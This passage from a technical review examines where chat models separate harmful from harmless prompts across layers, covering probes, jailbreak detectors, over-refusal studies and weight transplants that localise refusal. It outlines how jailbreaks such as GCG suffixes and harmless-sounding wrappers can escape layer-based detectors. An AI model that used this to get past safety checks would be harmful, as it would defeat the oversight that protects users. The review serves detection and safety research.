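Averaging the weights keeps the first term on the right and discards the covariance, which is what a prompt-dependent gate adds.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. In the example, layer 5 gets an average weight of 0.80 if 90% of the prompts are harmless, but only 0.20 if 90% are harmful. In the second case the peak moves to layer 20, although the model and the gate are the same. It is safer to report a separate profile for each kind of prompt, along with how much the weights vary within each kind.

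### Gains in translation and speech

The idea predates chat models. In *Dynamic Layer Aggregation for Neural Machine Translation with Routing-by-Agreement*, Dou, Tu and colleagues (2019) compared static and input-dependent ways of combining layers in an English–German translation model. Each layer had a weight for every entry of its state instead of a single weight, and the input-dependent versions recomputed these weights at every position in the sentence. The researchers measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation.

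| Combination of layers | Added parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (top layer only) | 0 | 27.31 |
| Static weights | 14.7 million | 27.73 |
| Input-dependent weights | 25.2 million | 28.33 |
| EM routing | 56.8 million | 28.81 |

EM routing is an iterative procedure that gives more influence to layers whose outputs agree. The more flexible methods in the table also have more parameters, so the effects of flexibility and size can't be fully separated. Size probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because an ordinary translation model with 264 million parameters scored 28.58, below the EM routing model, which is about half as large. But Dou and colleagues trained the combination as part of the translation system, so their results don't show how a gate would perform on a frozen model.

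*VARAN* made a similar comparison in speech. For each recording, it averages every layer's states over time, mixes information between layers and computes one softmax weight per layer. It tested this on four speech models, each trained further in two ways. Averaged over the eight combinations, the results were:

| Data set and measure | Last layer | Static weights | Input-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
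| RAVDESS, emotion (accuracy, %) | 48.4 | 61.4 | 67.3 |
| IEMOCAP, emotion (accuracy, %) | 68.9 | 68.5 | 69.6 |
| GigaSpeech, transcription (word errors, %; lower is better) | 36.3 | 49.8 | 36.9 |

Input-dependent weights beat static ones on average in all three rows, but only the RAVDESS result looks like a clear success. The gain on IEMOCAP is about one percentage point. On GigaSpeech, the last layer alone beat static weights in six of the eight combinations, and on average it slightly beat the input-dependent weights too.

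Besides making the weights depend on the input, *VARAN* gives every layer its own prediction head and blends the heads' predictions, while the static version blends the layers' states and makes one prediction. The experiments don't test the two changes separately. Input-dependent weighting also had two extra settings to tune, with up to 21 combinations for emotion recognition. The learning rates tried for emotion recognition were at most 0.0001. If the static weights were trained at the same rates with an optimizer similar to Adam, each layer's score could move by only about 0.1 in 1,000 steps, so the static version may have stayed close to a plain average.

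The results are also weak evidence of which layers matter for a given recording. A penalty in training pulls each recording's weights towards a preset distribution over layers, which the researchers chose by its performance on validation data. They plot the chosen distributions and infer from them where useful features lie, but they don't plot the weights of individual recordings or test them as explanations.

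### Hallucination probes and text embeddings

The closest experiments on chat models concern hallucination, meaning false or unsupported answers. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a probe called CLAP. It reduces each layer's hidden state at the end of an answer to 128 numbers, then passes all the layers through a small transformer, whose attention can differ from answer to answer. The comparison method closest to static pooling also reduces each layer's state, but then concatenates the results and applies fixed coefficients.

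AUC is the percentage chance that a probe ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so 50 is no better than guessing. On Llama 7B, versions of similar size had the following AUC scores.

| Probe | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on cities | Trained on Natural Questions, tested on cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficients | 82.6 | 86.9 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
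| CLAP | 82.0 | 86.6 | 57.4 | 55.8 |

Fixed coefficients were slightly better on familiar kinds of questions. On the unfamiliar city questions, CLAP led by 0.6 and 1.4 points. Suresh and colleagues call this advantage significant, but it is small next to standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.6 over three seeds. Both probes also scored close to chance on the city questions.

Another experiment by Suresh and colleagues gives better evidence for choosing layers per prompt. They trained a separate linear probe on every layer and tested the probes on unfamiliar data. One strategy always used the layer that had been most accurate on validation data, while another used whichever layer's probe was most confident about each answer. Judging by CLAP's average gain over each strategy, choosing by confidence worked better than using a fixed layer in four of five models. In two of them it also beat CLAP. Choosing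 by confidence needs no gate, and anyone can see which layer's probe produced each verdict. Suresh and colleagues leave the role of each layer within CLAP to future work.

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five probes on Llama-2-7B, using answers that another model had labelled. On 5,000 held-out answers, a probe that averages all layers and tokens had an AUC of 0.744. Processing each layer separately and adding up the results raised this to 0.807, and attention across the layers at each token gave 0.829. The two probes that apply attention to both tokens and layers did best, with 0.849 and 0.858.

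The steady improvement may not come from flexible layer weights, because the probes also differ in size and in how they combine tokens. The probe built most directly around choosing layers at each token was also not the best. To find the layers that carry the signal, Salehmohamed and colleagues analysed the probe that handles layers separately, and found a stronger signal in deeper layers. According to its formula, that probe adds up the layers' outputs without attention weights, so their analysis doesn't test a prompt-dependent profile.

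Results are mixed for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning for search and comparison. In *Pooling And Attention*, Tang and Yang (2024) trained queries over the states of all 32 layers of Mistral-7B and added a trained vector to each layer's state. Those vectors alone contain 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. Tang and Yang compared this method with a trained pooling step that uses only the last layer.

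When each token could draw only on earlier ones, as in chat models, using all the layers made no significant difference on any of four types of task. The changes ranged from −0.0011 to +0.0059 on scores between about 0.44 and 0.84. When tokens could draw on the whole text, using all the layers helped on all four, by 0.0013 to 0.034. Tang and Yang didn't test a version with static layer weights, so the gains may come from using more layers rather than from weighting them differently for each text. Their main analysis compares task scores and doesn't examine which layers the queries favoured.

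### Choosing layers in a jailbreak detector

Safety detectors can fix their layers in advance or choose them for each prompt. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) fixes one layer in advance. FrameShield-Crit, a version of its jailbreak detector, tests layers in the second half of the model on 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts. It keeps the layer with the largest Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical spread. Dividing by the spread prevents a layer from being chosen just because its numbers are large, which is a risk with GRACE's distance loss. Another version uses the last layer, on the grounds that it contains information from all the others.

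*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) chooses which layers to bypass for each prompt. It compares each layer's output with patterns learned beforehand to estimate the probability that the layer shows signs of a jailbreak, and bypasses every layer where that probability exceeds 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts unaffected. Bypassing only the attention components stopped 61 of the jailbreaks.

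Unlike pooling weights, these scores don't have to sum to one, so a low score at one layer can't push up the score of another. Bypassing the chosen layers also tests whether they affect the model's behaviour, which a pooling profile doesn't do. Comparing this method with always bypassing the same layers would test whether choosing layers for each prompt helps.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* notes that an attack that affects many layers weakly may not cross the fixed threshold at any layer. A static blend could do better against it. Averaging 16 layers that each have a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 raises the ratio to 4 if their noise is independent, but leaves it at 1 if they all share the same noise.

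## What layer-by-layer measurements find

Measuring each layer separately avoids making the layers compete for a fixed total weight. Most such measurements show that the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts separate within the first few layers and stay separate through the last. The measurements may be picking up something other than harm, because the two sets of prompts usually differ in other ways too.

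### Comparing pairs of prompts

The simplest measurement needs no training. It compares the hidden states of two prompts after each layer using cosine similarity, first for pairs of normal prompts and then for pairs of one normal and one malicious prompt. Averaging over many pairs of each kind gives two curves, and a gap between them at a given layer means that the model's hidden states differ between normal and malicious prompts at that depth.

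*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024) used this comparison to argue that a small band of adjacent middle layers in a chat model is crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. To find the ends of the band, the researchers also rescaled layers' parameters and looked at refusals of harmless requests, so their result doesn't rest on the cosine gap alone.

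The gap itself has a simple formula. Scale every hidden state to length 1, and let μ_N and μ_M be the average normal and malicious states at some layer. For randomly drawn pairs, the average cosine is μ_N · μ_N between two normal prompts and μ_N · μ_M between a normal and a malicious one, so

gap = μ_N · (μ_N − μ_M).

Only the part of the difference between μ_N and μ_M that points along μ_N affects the gap. If μ_N is (0.9, 0) and μ_M is (0.9, 0.3), both averages are 0.81 and there is no gap, although a probe that uses the second number might separate the prompts well. If μ_M is (0.7, 0) instead, the gap is 0.18. A gap can therefore open at a middle layer because the difference has changed direction, even if a probe could already detect the difference at a much earlier layer. Any consistent difference between the two sets of prompts can produce a gap, including a difference in topic.

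Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, used cosine similarity to study over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They found that the kind of harmless prompts models tend to refuse were more similar to malicious prompts than ordinary harmless prompts were. They attribute over-refusal to this overlap, but these prompts usually share vocabulary with dangerous requests, which could raise the similarity by itself.

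### One probe per layer

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained two classifiers to tell malicious prompts from normal ones using the final token's hidden state after each layer. One classifier was linear and the other was a neural network with 100 hidden units. The malicious prompts came from three public benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, both classifiers passed 95% accuracy after the first few layers.

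In a harder test, the classifiers had to distinguish normal prompts, plain malicious prompts and jailbreaks, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. These are the results for four of the ten chat models:

| Model | Layers | Linear, after layer 1 | Neural network, after layer 1 | First layer where linear passes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 85% | 97% | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 76% | 99% | 4 |
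| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 72% | 97% | 6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 32 | 39% | 98% | 4 |

How early the three kinds of prompt can be told apart depends on the classifier. In Mistral, the linear classifier is barely above chance after layer 1, while the neural network is almost perfect. The information is already present after layer 1, but the linear classifier can't use it until a few layers later.

The 97% accuracy after a single layer also calls for caution, because the classifier is probably recognising vocabulary and format. By then the model has run attention only once, so the final token's state is little more than a processed mixture of the prompt's word vectors. Some of the jailbreaks had very recognisable formats, since GCG, one of the methods Zhou and colleagues used, appends an optimised string of tokens to the request.

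Zhou and colleagues argue that their classifiers can't overfit, because accuracy was near chance on the vectors that enter the first layer. But in the chat format the final token has the same starting vector for every prompt, so no classifier could do better than chance there. The linear classifier scored exactly 31.3% in all ten models. This result is therefore weak evidence about overfitting at later layers, where the states differ between prompts.

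### Margins across depth

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, asked what a detector gains from seeing every layer. They tested nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, on seven safety benchmarks. At each layer they turned the final prompt token's hidden state into a margin, a number that is positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side. They computed it in three ways:

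- the distance to the average unsafe state minus the distance to the average safe state (the centroid margin)
- the average cosine distance to the eight nearest unsafe training examples minus that to the eight nearest safe ones
- the score of a linear probe trained on that layer.

Each prompt then has three margin profiles, and Geometry-Lite describes each profile with 13 numbers, including measures of position, movement and shape. Suppose a six-layer model gives a prompt the margins 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −2 and −1.5. For position, the final margin is −1.5, the lowest is −2, and four of the six layers are on the unsafe side. For movement, the steps towards the unsafe side add up to 3. For shape, the profile first crosses the boundary at layer 3. A logistic regression combines all 39 numbers into one prediction.

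The table gives AUC scores on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks, tested on the seventh, and averaged the scores over all seven choices of test benchmark.

| Detector | Same benchmarks in training and test | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final layer | 0.933 | not reported |
| Probe on the best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| Linear-probe scores from all layers | 0.954 | 0.889 |
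| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

The choice of layer made little difference on familiar benchmarks. The layer that did best on validation data beat the final layer by only 0.008 on average, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two tied. In GRACE's ablation, the final layer scored far worse than the learned blend, but the score measured distances between clusters, and a linear probe can still separate classes that score badly on this measure.

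Using every layer helped more when false alarms had to be rare. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Geometry-Lite caught 75% of unsafe prompts, while the best single layer caught 69%.

Sim and Park removed groups of features to see which mattered. Position alone scored 0.954, almost the same as the full set, while movement alone scored 0.900 and shape alone 0.851. An unsafe prompt is identifiable mainly because it stays on the unsafe side across many layers. This is consistent with a running sum, in which a signal written early remains in later states. It also means there may be no best layer, and Sim and Park don't name one.

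For each of three kinds of margin, Sim and Park measured how far apart the averages for safe and unsafe prompts were in late layers, relative to the spread within each class. On the three hardest unseen benchmarks, the linear probes kept only 31% of the separation they had on their training data, while the centroid margin kept about 95%. The centroid margin started with much less separation, but on its own it detected unsafe prompts in these benchmarks better than all three margins together (0.837 against 0.821). The linear probes had evidently learned features that distinguished the classes in the training benchmarks but not in the new ones.

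### A signal that weakens later?

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* that models detect harmful prompts in their middle layers but that later layers override the signal. They trained a small neural-network probe on every layer of seven Llama and Qwen models with 28 to 80 layers. In their discussion, they place the strongly separable states roughly 50–70% of the way through the model.

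Liu and colleagues' own results don't single out the layers between 50% and 70% of a model's depth. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, their probes separate the classes sharply after layer 1 and generally improve with depth. They also built a detector from layers that separated the classes well without duplicating one another. For Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20, and only layer 20 falls in that range.

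The evidence for later weakening comes from harmful prompts that were reworded or wrapped in harmless-sounding text. When the wrapping came before the request, the probes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B kept detecting harm in early layers but often missed it in deep ones. Wrapping placed after the request mainly disrupted the intermediate layers, which were supposed to be the most reliable. Where detection fails therefore depends on the attack. It may also depend on the probe, which was trained on unwrapped text. If wrapping makes a layer's hidden states unlike any in the probe's training data, the probe can fail there even though the model still represents the harm.

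Liu and colleagues also compared the hidden states of original and altered prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity for attacks that changed the meaning, such as role-play, was about 0.7–0.8 in early layers and fell below 0.6 after layer 25 of 28. They interpret this drop as the point where the model abandons refusal. But the last layers prepare the next token, so the states should diverge there whenever the two prompts lead to different first words. The difference in output may therefore have been determined in earlier layers.

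### Do the reported depths agree?

| Source | Model | What was measured | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 chat models, 32–80 layers | Linear classifier first passes 95% | 1–6 | 3–13% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 36 layers | Probe separates the classes | 1 onwards | 3–100% |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 chat models, 28–80 layers | Strong separation, according to their discussion | varies | 50–70% |
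| *Safety Layers* | Chat models | Layers crucial for telling malicious from normal | a middle band | middle |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B chat, 32 layers | Hidden states decode to words with a positive or negative tone | 16–24 | 50–75% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers | Attacked prompts diverge from the originals | after 25 | last 11% |
| Khanna and colleagues (GRACE) | Unnamed, 30 layers | Learned weights peak | 12–20 | 40–67% |
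| Borah and colleagues (AQI) | 30 layers | Learned weights described as dominant | 11–24 | 37–80% |

The depths agree only loosely, and much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The trained classifiers can separate the prompts almost from the first layer. Words associated with answering or refusing appear in the second half of the model, and the effects of an attack are largest near the last layer. "The middle layers" is also a loose term. The ranges given for GRACE and AQI cover 30% and 47% of the model, so they would overlap with many possible results.

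### Harm or topic?

Most of these experiments compare dangerous requests with everyday ones. The two sets differ in harm, but also in topic, wording and source. A probe can get a perfect score by learning any of these differences. Four invented prompts show how to tell a probe for dangerous vocabulary from a probe for harm:

| Prompt | Harmful? | Vocabulary probe | Harm probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I poison my neighbour? | yes | flags | flags |
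| How do I bake bread? | no | passes | passes |
| How do I treat food poisoning? | no | flags | passes |
| What could I put in his tea so he never wakes up? | yes | passes | flags |

If the data contain only prompts like the first two, the probes are indistinguishable. The question about food poisoning is like those in XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with prompts that are unsafe. OR-Bench, a more recent collection, also tests for over-refusal.

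Zhang and colleagues ran this control on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained linear and neural-network probes on each layer with 100 malicious prompts from WildJailbreak and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, after removing any instruction that a model might refuse. The probes separated these two sets well at many layers, but they also classified 100 harmless OR-Bench prompts much like malicious ones.

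Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can't effectively distinguish OR-Bench prompts from malicious ones. The experiment shows only that the probes didn't distinguish them, and the probes weren't trained to. They may have learned to detect dangerous vocabulary, or a coming refusal, since the models refused none of the harmless training prompts. Training a probe to separate the two kinds of prompt would test whether the hidden states contain the distinction.

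Sim and Park's results suggest that they can. With XSTest left out of training, Geometry-Lite ranked its unsafe prompts above its safe ones with an AUC of 0.996, and the best single layer reached 0.975. This is consistent with the OR-Bench result, because AUC measures only ranking, while a classifier also needs a threshold. If a probe scores every unsafe prompt 0.9 and every safe one 0.8, its AUC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag all the prompts as unsafe. Sim and Park also trained on a more varied set of prompts.

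Other benchmarks were much harder than XSTest. When Sim and Park left out BeaverTails or ToxicChat, the best single layer's AUC was about 0.75, more than 0.2 below the XSTest result. Choosing the best layer instead of the last raised AUC by just 0.008 on familiar data, so the choice of prompts can matter far more than the choice of layer.

Liu and colleagues used even narrower data for their probes. The harmful class was 1,000 prompts derived from sexually explicit images, and the harmless class was 1,000 descriptions of home scenes written by an OpenAI model. They matched the two classes in structure. For example, one harmless prompt describes three friends with red hair enjoying themselves in a living room, and the harmful version describes them as "hot redheads". Matching removes some differences, but the classes still come from different sources, and neither consists of requests for dangerous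 help.

Probes built on these data transferred to some other attacks. The multi-layer detector flagged about 91% of a set of jailbreak prompts, but the set contained no harmless prompts, so this result doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms. On a mixed collection that included tweets, accuracy was about 84% in all six models listed, but AUC was only 0.60 to 0.78. High accuracy with a low AUC usually means most of the examples belong to one class, so this result is weak evidence of a general signal for harm.

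### Matched statements

Matched pairs go further by keeping nearly all the wording the same. For *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) built 625 pairs of statements that differ by a negation, such as "Stealing is fine" and "Stealing is not fine" (a mild, invented example). The word "not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so a probe that only detected "not" would be right about 53% of the time. A second set of 622 pairs mixes negations with independently worded statements on the same subject.

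Their probe uses no labels for harm. It reads the hidden state after "Yes" or "No" has been added to a statement, and gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the result is true. Training minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalises the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. The statement's score is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and Sadiekh and colleagues check whether scores above and below 0.5 match the safe and harmful labels.

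They ran this on every layer of 16 models. The share of layers that separated the statements was much smaller than in the other studies:

| Models | Layers with accuracy of at least 62.5% | Layers with accuracy of at least 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion parameters | 19% | 1.6% |
| 2 billion parameters or more | 52.4% | 28% |

Even in the larger models, which were versions of Llama-3 8B and of Gemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters, most layers scored below 75%, whereas Zhou and colleagues' classifiers passed 95% at nearly every layer. Matching probably explains part of the difference. But this probe was also trained without labels, which makes it weaker, and judging a statement is a different task from recognising a dangerous request. Training a probe with labels on the same pairs would show how much of the drop comes from the matching.

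Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the extra token but removes the negation. They measured the effect with a contradiction index, which is high when the probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both. If the probe gives the "Yes" versions probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14, and the "No" versions the complements, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 ≈ 0.20. In the larger models, swapping "not" for "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average, while rewording the pairs changed it by only 0.07. The probes therefore seem to respond to what the negation means, at least in the larger models.

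Shuffling the labels is a more common control, but it tests for flaws in the procedure instead. The researcher assigns "harmful" and "harmless" at random and retrains the probe. If test accuracy doesn't fall to chance, something is wrong with the procedure, such as picking the best of 32 layers by test score. With 60 test prompts, as in a 70:30 split of Zhang and colleagues' 200, chance accuracy has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the best of many layers could easily reach 60% on random labels.

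Shuffling the labels can't reveal whether the probes detect topic rather than harm, because it breaks the labels' link to both. A more informative control would train the same probes to separate two harmless topics, such as cooking and travel. If accuracy rose at the same layers, the curve for harmful prompts would be weak evidence about harm in particular.

### Models without safety training

Running the same probes on a base model, which has had no chat or safety training, shows whether the separation depends on that training.

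Zhou and colleagues made this comparison across five model families. Their classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy in base models, about the same as in chat models. The researchers conclude that models learn ethical concepts before alignment. The result shows that the separation precedes safety training, but not that it reflects ethical concepts. A base model must represent topics to predict text, and topic alone could separate these prompts.

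The logit lens did show a difference between the chat and base models. It applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which words that state makes most likely. At about layers 16–24 of Llama-2-7B chat, normal prompts produced words with a positive tone and malicious prompts produced negative ones. The base model produced formatting words such as "answer" for both. This is better evidence that chat and safety training added something, and it concerns refusal rather than harm recognition.

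Across seven chat models, the ones whose middle layers gave more consistent words for malicious prompts were also harder to jailbreak (correlation −0.81). The sample is small and comes from only a few developers, and more safety training could increase both consistency and resistance to jailbreaks without one causing the other. The lens also misses any refusal signal stored in a form unlike the model's output words, so refusal may not begin at layer 16.

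Newer work repeats only parts of this. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with words such as "sure" for harmless prompts, "sorry" for malicious ones, and a mixture of the two for OR-Bench prompts. They didn't test a base model, but Sadiekh and colleagues compared base and tuned models and found that the tuned ones separated their matched statements more accurately and contradicted themselves less. The tuned group included a Llama model trained specifically to classify unsafe content, so the gain may not come from ordinary safety training.

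These findings are compatible if base models already represent what a prompt is about, and later training sharpens finer distinctions and connects them to refusal. Testing this would require a single experiment that uses matched requests and applies the same labelled probe to every layer of each model's base and chat versions.

### The example sets of GRACE and AQI

Neither GRACE nor AQI used these controls for its layer weights. Both contrast exam questions with toxic text or attacks. Their datasets, as described, contain no matched pairs and no set of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous.

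GRACE found that in the DPO-trained model, the jailbreaks were on average much closer to the exam questions than to the toxic examples. This suggests that harm was not the main difference between its examples. Khanna and colleagues call this closeness latent camouflage, but format could also explain it, if the exam questions and the jailbreaks both look like a question with an answer and the toxic examples look like ordinary web text.

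GRACE's weights peak at 40–67% of the model's depth, which overlaps with the range where Zhou and colleagues saw positive and negative words. GRACE's examples contain no refusals, so the overlap is not evidence that the weights locate refusal.

Retraining the weights on different examples would directly test what the peak at layers 12–20 reflects. One run could replace the harmful examples with harmless text that isn't from an exam. If the weights still peaked at those layers, the peak would not be specific to harm. Another run could use the safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest, which can't be told apart by exam format. If the peak moved, the original profile depended on the choice of datasets.

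Repeating the runs on a base model might well give a similar profile, since Zhou and colleagues could separate their prompts about equally well in base models. Testing AQI on a base model is just as important, because Borah and colleagues present its score as a measure of alignment. If a base model scored well when exam questions were compared with hate speech, the score would partly reflect how different those two kinds of text are.

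## What changing layers shows about refusal

To test whether refusal depends on a layer, researchers change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Neither high probe accuracy nor a large learned weight shows this dependence.

### Readable but unused

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test of this kind for grammar. A probe can read a word's part of speech from BERT's hidden states, but BERT may not need that information to predict words. The researchers erased it from the hidden states, passed them to the part of the model that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed. The predictions should get worse if BERT relied on the information and stay about the same if it didn't. The researchers concluded that a probe's high accuracy on a property does not mean the model uses that property for its main task.

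In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six chat models that had lost nearly all their refusals through further training on harmful examples. They trained probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the retrained ones. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.995, so whatever the probes detected was not enough to produce refusals.

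The models may not have been separating the prompts by harm, either. A classifier that used only the words in each prompt reached an AUC of about 0.84, and three base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their chat versions. But Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harm.

### Moving safety-trained weights into a sibling model

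An intervention can also add refusal to a model that lacks it. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a sibling without that training, to see which weights were enough to make the sibling refuse. They used two pairs:

- RealSafe-R1-7B and its sibling DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 28 layers each (the RealSafe pair)
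- saferlhf_ultra_sft and its sibling Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers each (the Llama pair).

The models in a pair have the same architecture, so any change in behaviour comes from the copied weights. Those weights may reflect ordinary instruction training as well as safety training. Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as a fine-tuned version of the instruction-following Llama-3.1-8B, but they list its sibling only as Llama-3.1-8B, which could mean the plain pretrained model.

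The harmful prompts came from three benchmarks. From each one, Zong and colleagues kept 30 prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the sibling answered. They then read the hybrid models' answers and counted explicit refusals:

| Weights copied | RealSafe: TwinPrompt | RealSafe: SGXSTest | RealSafe: AdvBench | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
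| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In every column, copying the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. A larger check on the RealSafe pair, with 100 new prompts chosen in the same way, gave 61 refusals with the MLP weights and 8 with the attention weights. However, the MLPs hold roughly seven times as many parameters as the attention components in the RealSafe pair and four times as many in the Llama pair. Some of the difference may arise because Zong and colleagues replaced more of the model when they copied the MLP weights.

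In the Llama pair, almost all the refusals came from the first half of the network. But in the RealSafe pair, the second half produced at least as many refusals as the first, and many more in the larger check (44 against 24).

### Which block matters most?

Zong and colleagues next divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and copied one block at a time. They number layers from 0, so layers 8–11 are the ninth to the twelfth. These are the refusals out of 30 for the RealSafe pair:

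| Layers copied (MLP only) | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In the Llama pair, single blocks had almost no effect. Layers 8–11 gave two refusals on TwinPrompt and one on AdvBench, layers 4–7 gave one on TwinPrompt, and every other count was zero.

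Zong and colleagues also built up combinations greedily, at each step adding the block that raised the number of refusals most. The block at layers 8–11 was chosen first in all six searches (two pairs, three benchmarks), and this is their main evidence that refusal is concentrated there. But in four of the searches it added only one more refusal than the next-best block. In the other two it tied with other blocks and was chosen on a tie-break, which counted answers that were safe without being refusals.

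A difference of one refusal is smaller than the noise. The models generated their answers with some randomness, so the same model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on another. Zong and colleagues added the seven RealSafe blocks in three different orders and tested the resulting hybrids on harmless prompts from OR-Bench. With all seven blocks in place, the three hybrids are the same model, yet they refused 3, 3 and 6 of the same 30 prompts.

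In the larger check, copying layers 8–11 gave 13 refusals out of 100, and the next-best block, layers 20–23, gave 11. Copying the first five layers, the middle five, the last five or all the attention weights gave 8 each time. Eight may be close to the number that arises by chance, but the results tables don't include a rerun of the unmodified sibling, which would show that number.

The same block came first in all six searches, which is more convincing than any of the margins. If the blocks were interchangeable, the chance of this would be about 1 in 25,000. So the MLPs at layers 8–11 probably help more than the others on their own. But with 13 refusals, against 61 for all the MLPs, they hold only part of what makes the model refuse.

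### Layer 8 and the combinations

Within that block, Zong and colleagues copied single layers of the RealSafe model. Layer 8 alone gave 3, 5 and 6 refusals on the three benchmarks, compared with 7, 3 and 10 for the whole block, so it had close to half the block's effect or more each time. It led the other three layers on every benchmark, again by one refusal. They call this result exploratory, and they tested single layers only in this block, so a layer elsewhere might do as well. They skipped the experiment for the Llama pair because the whole block had produced at most two refusals, so testing its layers separately wouldn't have been informative.

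The effect of changing several layers together isn't the sum of their separate effects. Layers 8 and 9 together gave fewer refusals than layer 8 alone on all three benchmarks (2, 3 and 2). Blocks of layers can also give more refusals together than the sum of their separate counts. In the larger check, layers 8–11 gave 13 refusals and layers 16–19 gave at most 7, but together they gave 29.

Adding more safety-trained weights reduced refusals at least once in five of the six searches. The hybrid refused 24 of the TwinPrompt requests with six of the seven RealSafe blocks and 19 with all seven. In the Llama pair on SGXSTest, adding the seventh of eight blocks reduced refusals from 8 to 4.

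The greedy method probably exaggerates these drops. At most steps it picks the best of several noisy results, which inflates the count. At the last step only one block is left, so the count tends to fall back. The drop from 64 to 61 in the larger check could easily be noise of this kind, but the drop from 24 to 19 is harder to dismiss as noise.

### Comparing depths with GRACE and AQI

Layer numbers from models of different sizes need converting before they can be compared. Counting from 1 and dividing by the number of layers gives:

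| Source | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Best single block, RealSafe pair | 9–12 of 28 | 32–43% |
| Best single block, Llama pair | 9–12 of 32 | 28–38% |
| GRACE's learned weights | 12–20 of 30 | 40–67% |
| AQI's learned weights | 11–24 of 30 | 37–80% |

The ranges barely overlap. Only the last of the four RealSafe layers falls within GRACE's range, and none of the Llama layers do. AQI's range starts slightly earlier and includes two of the RealSafe layers and one of the Llama layers. The layer that Zong and colleagues call layer 8 lies at 32%, outside both ranges.

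The transplant results are compatible with the learned weights. Transplanting a layer tests what it contributes, while the learned weights show at which layers the examples are far apart. Because hidden states are running sums, the learned weights could peak later than the block that adds the signal, at 32–43% of depth.

### Freezing layers during training

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* located a middle band of layers, partly with the cosine gap, and tested it by fine-tuning the models with those layers fixed. The models kept far more of their ability to refuse than they did under full fine-tuning, which the researchers took as support for the band's importance.

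Freezing any large group of layers limits how much training can change a model, so the result needs a comparison with other layers. Lee and colleagues tested four models, freezing either the published band or the same number of layers elsewhere. The published band was the seventh to thirteenth of 32 layers in Llama-3-8B, for example, and the seventh to twelfth of 18 in Gemma-2B. When the training data included harmful examples, neither choice preserved much refusal, and the published band did not clearly do better than the other layers in any model. The original experiments used different training data, consisting of ordinary instructions and examples with a hidden trigger, so the two results can both be right.

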